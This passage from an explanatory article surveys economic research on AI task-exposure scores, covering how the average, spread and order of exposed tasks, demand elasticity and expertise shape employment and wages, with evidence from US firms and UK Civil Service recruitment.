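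The second term comes from workers shifting their time between tasks. If AI does a lot of one task and none of the others, workers can spend more hours on the rest, and those hours become more valuable because the job requires some of every task. In the earlier example of two activities that both average 0.5, C is 0 for the activity whose tasks all score 0.5, and 0.25 for the one where half the tasks score 1 and the rest score 0. The model therefore predicts a smaller loss of employment in the second case, and possibly a gain.

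The number b depends on the square of another quantity, so it can't be negative. In the model, uneven exposure therefore never hurts a job, but this is an assumption that only data can test.

### Employment in American firms, 2014 to 2023

To measure m and C, Hampole and colleagues needed to know what each firm used AI for. They used about 58 million LinkedIn profiles of people who worked at publicly traded US companies to identify employees who built AI systems. A language model extracted over a million uses of AI from those employees' job descriptions. A program then compared the text of each use with that of each O*NET task and treated the most similar 5% of pairs as matches.

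Hampole and colleagues measured a task's exposure as the share of a firm's AI uses that match it. They also scaled the averages and variances by how much AI each firm used. Two people in the same occupation can therefore have different scores if one works at Walmart and the other at JPMorgan Chase.

Firms that adopt AI differ from other firms in ways that affect hiring. To account for this, Hampole and colleagues used data on which universities each firm hired from between 2005 and 2009. Some of these universities later produced many AI specialists, which made it easier for firms that had hired from them to adopt AI. The researchers also estimated each task's exposure from AI uses at other firms, to reduce the influence of any one firm's own reasons for automating a task.

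The table shows the change in employment over five years when each measure rises by one standard deviation.

| Measure | Simple regression | Using hiring ties and other firms' AI uses |
|---|---|---|
| Average exposure | −5.7% to −8.7% | −10.4% to −15.6% |
| Concentration | +1.3% to +1.9% | +7.5% to +9.1% |
| Firm's overall use of AI | +10% to +11% | almost +20% |

In Hampole and colleagues' preferred estimates, a one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's average AI exposure lowers its share of the firm's employment by about 14.5%, while a one-standard-deviation increase in how concentrated that exposure is in a few tasks raises the share by about 7.5%.

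Average exposure and concentration have a correlation of about 0.67. A job with average exposure one standard deviation above the mean would typically have concentration about 0.67 standard deviations above its mean, which would offset 0.67 × 7.5 ≈ 5 points of the fall. Someone who knew only the average would predict a fall of roughly 9.5%, and would usually be right about the direction. The spread matters most for jobs with similar average exposure, such as sales managers and telemarketers. Both are similarly exposed on average to software that automates customer service, but the sales managers' exposure is more concentrated, so the model predicts smaller losses for them.

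The estimate for concentration is less certain than the estimate for the average. Using the hiring ties makes the concentration estimate about five times as large, while the estimate for the average roughly doubles. Hampole and colleagues attribute the difference to measurement error, which is plausible because many firms have only a few recorded uses of AI. But most of the estimated benefit of concentration still depends on the hiring ties validly isolating the effect of AI.

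The overall effects were modest. Among jobs at the 90th percentile of pay, average exposure alone lowered employment within firms by about 2.8% over five years, but the concentration of exposure in certain tasks reduced the loss to about 1.5%. Food preparation jobs had little exposure but lost 4.6% of their employment share, mainly because their employers rarely adopted AI and grew more slowly.

These figures compare jobs with one another, so they don't show whether AI raised or lowered total employment. Hampole and colleagues also left out computer and mathematical occupations, and résumé data overrepresents professionals. Most importantly, their data ends in 2023 and mostly covers older kinds of AI, such as fraud detection and sales forecasting. Generative AI may reach more of a job's tasks at once, which would leave workers with fewer other tasks to shift their time to.

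### Why the last tasks matter most

Time savings don't translate into output in a straight line. If AI does a share s of a job's work and takes no human time, the worker can finish the job in a fraction 1 − s of the old time, so output per hour rises by a factor of

1/(1 − s)

If AI cuts the time needed for the same work by 50%, output per hour doubles, and if it cuts the time by 90%, output per hour rises tenfold. Going from 90% to 95% doubles output per hour, while going from 50% to 55% raises it by only 11%.

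An average over workers can be very misleading. Suppose AI can do 10% of the work of half the people in an occupation and 90% of the work of the other half. The average is 50%, which suggests that output per hour will double. But output per hour would rise by a factor of 1.1 for the first half and 10 for the second, an average of about 5.6.

The usual exposure score is not the share s in this formula, so even an occupation with every task exposed might only double its output per hour.

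Higher output per hour can mean more jobs or fewer, depending on how much more customers buy at lower prices. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Imas gives the example of ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each can then make ten a day and customers don't want more calculators, the firm needs only one worker.

If labor is the only cost and prices fall in line with it, cutting the labor time per unit of output by a share s changes total hours of work to (1 − s)^(1 − E) times the old hours. Task scores contain no information about E, the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in sales for each 1% fall in price when changes are small. At s = 50%, hours fall by about 29% if E is 0.5, stay the same if E is 1, and double if E is 2.

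### Tasks that depend on one another

The formula also treats all hours of work as interchangeable, but doing one task badly can ruin the rest. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model a job's output as the product of the quality of each task. The name refers to the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, a worker has a fixed number of hours, so when AI takes over some tasks at a given quality, the worker has more time for the others.

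Imas explains the mathematics for a simple case in which a task's quality is proportional to the time spent on it. With n equal tasks, of which AI takes over k, output rises if

q^k × (n/(n − k))^(n − k) > 1

where q is the quality of AI's work relative to what the worker achieved before. If AI takes over five of ten tasks, the worker can spend twice as long on each of the other five. Their combined quality rises by a factor of 2⁵ = 32, so output doesn't fall even if AI does its five tasks only half as well as the worker did. If AI takes over nine tasks, the last one gets ten times as much time, and AI has to be at least 77% as good as the worker on each of the nine.

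Whether automating a task is profitable depends on which other tasks AI already does. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on one another in this way, scores that add up the risk to each task overstate job losses. They also conclude that partial automation can raise pay.

The large gains come from the assumption about time and quality, which seems too strong for many tasks. Checking an invoice for an hour instead of thirty minutes doesn't make it twice as good. The idea that more time improves quality is more convincing for work like teaching or legal advice, where extra time with a student or client is often useful.

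The protection can also end suddenly. Imas points out that a firm gains much more from automating the only task left in a job than from automating one of twenty, because automating the last task saves the whole wage. By this reasoning, long-haul truck drivers could be at greater risk than management consultants, although consultants have higher exposure scores. A driver's job is mostly one task, while a consultant does research, presentations, client meetings and other work. A reader of Imas's essay added that office workers might become increasingly valuable until AI can do their last few tasks, and then lose their jobs abruptly.

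### The order of the steps

Two jobs with the same average and spread can also have different savings because their steps come in a different order. If AI can do five of ten steps, work passes between AI and a person once when those five come first, but nine times when they alternate with the person's steps.

In the model from *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), when AI does several steps in a row, called a chain, a person checks only the result of the last step. Each break in the chain requires another check.

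Suppose a person needs 10 minutes for each step, and checking AI's work takes 8 minutes no matter how many steps it covers. AI gets each step right 90% of the time. After a failure, AI tries again and the person checks again.

| | Five steps in a row | Five alternating steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 59% (0.9⁵) | 90% for each step |
| Checking time | 13.5 minutes | 44.4 minutes |
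| Time saved out of 100 minutes | 36.5 minutes | 5.6 minutes |

If AI got each step right only 75% of the time, checking its work on the alternating steps would take longer than doing them without AI, so nobody would use it there. Using AI for the five steps in a row would still save about 16 minutes. A small improvement in AI can therefore reorganize one job and leave another unchanged, even if both have the same exposure score.

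A firm might even give AI a step that a person does better, so that AI can complete a series of steps without handing work back to a person partway through. For example, a data scientist who is good at finding data may still let AI find it if AI will then run the analysis and draft the report.

In an earlier version of the paper, Demirer and colleagues compared lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can hand over background research, slides and examples to AI together before class. A tutor needs the same kinds of help in the middle of a conversation with a student, which makes the work harder to hand over.

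They tested the model with the 2023 human exposure ratings and Anthropic's records of Claude use. For the order of the steps, they used business processes that practitioners had written down in sequence, and O*NET tasks that a language model had put in order. Three results fit the model:

- AI-executed steps occurred next to each other far more often than chance would produce.
- People were more likely to use AI for a given kind of step when they also used it for the neighboring steps.
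- When the same share of steps was exposed, people used AI for fewer steps if the exposed ones were scattered.

This is good evidence that the order of the work affects adoption. But neighboring steps often have similar descriptions, and a program that matches conversations to tasks could confuse them, which would also make AI use look clustered. The tests also cover how much people use AI, not what happens to employment.

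### Sorting jobs by both the average and the spread

Some researchers now classify jobs by both the average and the spread of their tasks' exposure scores. The most widely used classification is the International Labour Organization's set of exposure gradients, by Pawel Gmyrek and colleagues (2025). According to *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), the ILO researchers started from a Polish database of 29,753 tasks and asked 1,640 workers to judge the automation potential of 2,861 of them. Experts reviewed the answers, and the researchers trained a model on the reviewed answers to score the remaining tasks.

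Gmyrek and colleagues then sorted exposed occupations into four gradients, based on the average and standard deviation of their task scores. Occupations in the top gradient have high averages and little variation, so generative AI could do much of nearly every task. Those in the lower gradients have lower averages and more variation, so they include more tasks that still need a person. The gradients are more informative than an average, but they don't show which tasks those are.

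*AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* classifies UK Civil Service roles by both the average and the spread of their exposure scores. Ledingham and colleagues first separated the quarter of roles with the highest average scores from the rest. Within that high-scoring group, they called the quarter of roles with the least spread "Displacement" and the others "Augmentation". Among the remaining roles, they called the quarter with the most spread "Concentrated" and the others "Insulated". The standard deviations in the table are the square roots of the average variances.

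| Role type | Average score | Standard deviation among tasks | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 0.48 | 0.08 | 6% |
| Augmentation | 0.47 | 0.14 | 19% |
| Concentrated | 0.35 | 0.16 | 19% |
| Insulated | 0.32 | 0.10 | 56% |

Displacement and Augmentation roles have almost the same average exposure, so an ordinary exposure score could not tell them apart. Ledingham and colleagues expect firms to leave some Displacement posts empty when people quit. They expect firms to have more reason to redesign Augmentation roles, because these combine tasks AI can do with tasks it can't.

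The labels sound more definite than the numbers justify. The shares of staff follow from the rule, which selects a quarter of a quarter, or about 6%, of any workforce, so they are not evidence that AI threatens 6% of Civil Service jobs. The difference in spread is also fairly small. Even in an Augmentation role, most tasks score within about 0.14 of the average, so few roles divide neatly into tasks for AI and tasks for people.

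The idea behind the Augmentation label is that people will use the time they save for work that AI does less well. Ledingham and colleagues tested this by asking a language model to redesign 10,000 of these roles. Where the redesign saved time, it saved an average of 2.7 hours a week. The model filled that time mostly with routine reporting and monitoring, which scored 0.55 for automation potential, compared with 0.41 for the tasks that stayed in the role. Managers might choose better, but this suggests that a wide spread isn't automatically beneficial.

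### Recruitment after ChatGPT

The Civil Service data also provides the strongest argument for using the plain average. Ledingham and colleagues divided the adverts into 949 occupations, each a combination of department, profession and grade. They calculated the average and spread of task scores from adverts published before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, then examined how the number of posts advertised changed afterwards.

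In the first year, the link between average exposure and advertised posts was weak. In the second year, an occupation with average exposure one standard deviation higher had 10.4% fewer advertised posts, relative to its earlier level. The relationship remained statistically significant through March 2026. It also held when the researchers dropped the largest occupations, excluded the pandemic from the comparison period, or used the average without the spread.

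The effect of spread was positive in every year, as the model of Hampole and colleagues predicts, but not statistically significant in any year. In the second year, one standard deviation more spread went with 3.5% more posts, which could easily be chance. The effect also changed a lot when Ledingham and colleagues varied the sample, and it was never significant when they used the spread without the average.

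A department that wanted to know where recruitment would fall needed only the average exposure score. Adding the spread of task scores didn't reliably improve the prediction, even though about 65% of the variance in those scores lies within roles.

Other findings also support taking averages seriously. Lund and colleagues describe a study by Dominski and Lee in which employment fell by 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points between early 2023 and early 2025 in occupations with 10 points more exposure. They also cite a study that predicted unemployment risk from several exposure scores. No single score did well, but a combination explained about 30% of the differences between occupations. Murugan and colleagues found that national averages of the ILO's scores predicted how much people in different countries use AI.

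Still, the Civil Service result doesn't rule out an effect of spread. The 3.5% estimate is larger than the 1.3% to 1.9% that Hampole and colleagues found with simple regressions in a much larger dataset, so the test may be too imprecise to detect an effect of realistic size. Random rating errors also make spread harder to measure than an average.

The difference could also be real. A company that becomes more productive can sell more and hire more people, while a government department may use the gain to improve a service or manage with fewer staff. Ledingham and colleagues suggest this explanation but had no data on AI use or output to test it, so we also can't tell how much of the fall in recruitment was due to AI. Both measures had already started to drift shortly before ChatGPT came out.

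### Who gains and loses inside one occupation

Employment in an occupation can stay the same while some of its workers lose a lot of pay. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) models workers who are better at some tasks than others but must do every task in their job.

Suppose two clerks each spend half their time on records and half on customers. The first produces $30 an hour on records and $20 on customers, and the second does the reverse, so both earn $25. If AI takes over the records, and we ignore the value of AI's work, the first clerk's output falls to $20 an hour and the second's rises to $30, while the average stays at $25.

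The first clerk may then leave for another job that pays $22, a loss of 12%. Average pay in the occupation rises to $30, so someone who looked only at the average might conclude that AI had helped clerks. People who are good with customers but slow at records, and who previously earned more elsewhere, may now join the occupation.

To estimate how large these effects could be, Freund and Mann grouped O*NET's tasks into 38 categories and had a language model estimate how much time each occupation spends on each one. Only 2% of occupations spend more than half their time on a single category. They estimated people's skills from the wages and job changes in a US survey that has followed the same people since 1979. For example, if someone has worked as both a software engineer and an economist, their engineering wage helps to estimate their coding skill, and their wage as an economist then helps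 to estimate their writing skill. Freund and Mann used the 2023 exposure ratings to determine which tasks AI would automate.

In one set of projections, average wages rise in the most exposed occupations, largely because the mix of workers changes. Office workers who specialize in processing information tend to leave and earn less. Those better at coordination or dealing with customers stay and earn more, and people who switch into the exposed occupations gain the most.

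These are projections, not observed changes in pay. Freund and Mann kept the price of each occupation's output fixed, so the results leave out falling prices and changes in demand. But the basic argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A worker's prospects depend on whether AI does the tasks that the worker is best at, which can't be determined from the average or spread of an occupation's scores.

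The effect on jobs and pay also depends on how much expertise the automated tasks require. David Autor and Neil Thompson examined this in *Expertise* (2025). Suppose a bookkeeper's day is split evenly between entering data and resolving discrepancies between accounts, and AI takes over one of the two tasks. If it takes over the data entry, the remaining work requires more expertise. Fewer people can do it, so pay may rise while employment falls. If it resolves the discrepancies instead, many more people can do the remaining work, so pay may fall while employment rises.

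Their framework helps explain why automating routine tasks often raised wages in occupations that did a lot of routine work, even though employment in them fell. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, Gans concludes that wages and employment can move in opposite directions, which means one exposure score can't predict both.

Firms can also change which tasks belong to which job. In the model in Gans (2026), *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, a job's pay rises or falls with the expertise its most expert task requires, if the price of expertise stays the same. Protecting a senior job's set of tasks can preserve that job but eliminate the junior role that used to include the automated task.

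Ledingham and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they asked a language model to remove one post from each of 80 Civil Service teams and reorganize the remaining work. The model removed a junior post in 33 teams and a mid-level post in 47. It never removed a senior post, although 54 teams had them. Its most common reasons were that the post had little decision-making authority and that its duties overlapped with those of colleagues.
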